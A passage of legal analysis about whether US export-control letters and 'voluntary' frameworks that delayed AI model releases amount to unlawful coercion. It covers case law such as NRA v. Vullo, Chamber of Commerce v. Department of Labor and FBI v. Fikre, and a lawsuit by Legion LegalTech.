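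In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a regulator with real power. The gun group claimed that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Justice Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize and persuade, but may not threaten to use their power to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's words and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not excuse Vullo.

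Several of these factors support a claim that AI companies are under pressure. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the path in the June order. Kessler has the authority to issue more letters, and he connected that authority to a program that is supposed to be voluntary. He spoke in July, so his words cannot have influenced OpenAI's decision in June, but they are relevant to any company that has joined since.

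But Bantam Books and Vullo protect only speech. A developer would have to show that releasing its model is speech, which no higher court has decided, and that officials wanted to suppress it. An official who delays a model to test whether it can break into a bank's computers is probably not trying to suppress speech, but one who demanded that a chatbot change its answers about an election before release would be.

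An older ruling about workplace safety may be more useful to a company that cannot rely on the First Amendment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration could lawfully inspect employers with high injury rates, but it told them it would do so unless they joined a "cooperative" program that asked for more than the law required. In Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor (1999), a federal appeals court in Washington held that this was in substance a binding rule, and that the agency should have sought public comment before adopting it.

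The August framework looks similar if developers believe that the alternative is an export letter. But the procedural law the employers used does not apply to functions carried out under the export Act, and it makes an exception for military functions. The government would probably invoke both exemptions, though it would have more trouble claiming the export one for a program that the Treasury helps to run under an executive order.

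### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the June 12 letter, the delay of GPT-5.6, the August framework or the September accord. The only known lawsuit comes from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells software to lawyers. It sued on June 23 because its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside and called the harm "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

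Federal law limits suits like Legion's. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export control functions from the sections on rulemaking and from those that normally let people challenge agency decisions in court. Constitutional claims probably survive, since the Supreme Court does not read a statute to bar them unless Congress is very clear. A claim that the Commerce Department misread the Act is much harder to win. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese company that the department had blacklisted over forced labor had to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory command, and failed. The appeals court that decided that case also hears appeals from the court where Legion sued.

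Legion does have one argument of the right kind. It claims that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a sanctions law protects from government control. Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, specifically says that the Secretary "may not control" technology described in the same part of the sanctions law, although the Harvard essay describes the protection as a limit that export rules lack. In 2020 a judge of the same court held that the protection probably covered TikTok's videos and blocked a Commerce Department ban on new downloads of the app. Legion could still lose, because the protection does not cover information controlled on national security grounds under an older export law.

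The government can also argue that the case is moot because Lutnick withdrew the letter. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because it had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick expressly kept the option of restoring the controls, which helps Legion on this point.

Developers are best placed to sue. A developer could ignore a letter and contest the penalty, but a willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic might also have argued that the administration was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in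 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that a California court found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another made under a different law.

Anthropic is fighting that designation in court, but it did not join Legion's suit over the export letter. Asked about the case while its two models were still offline, the company said it was grateful to the administration for its "ongoing partnership".
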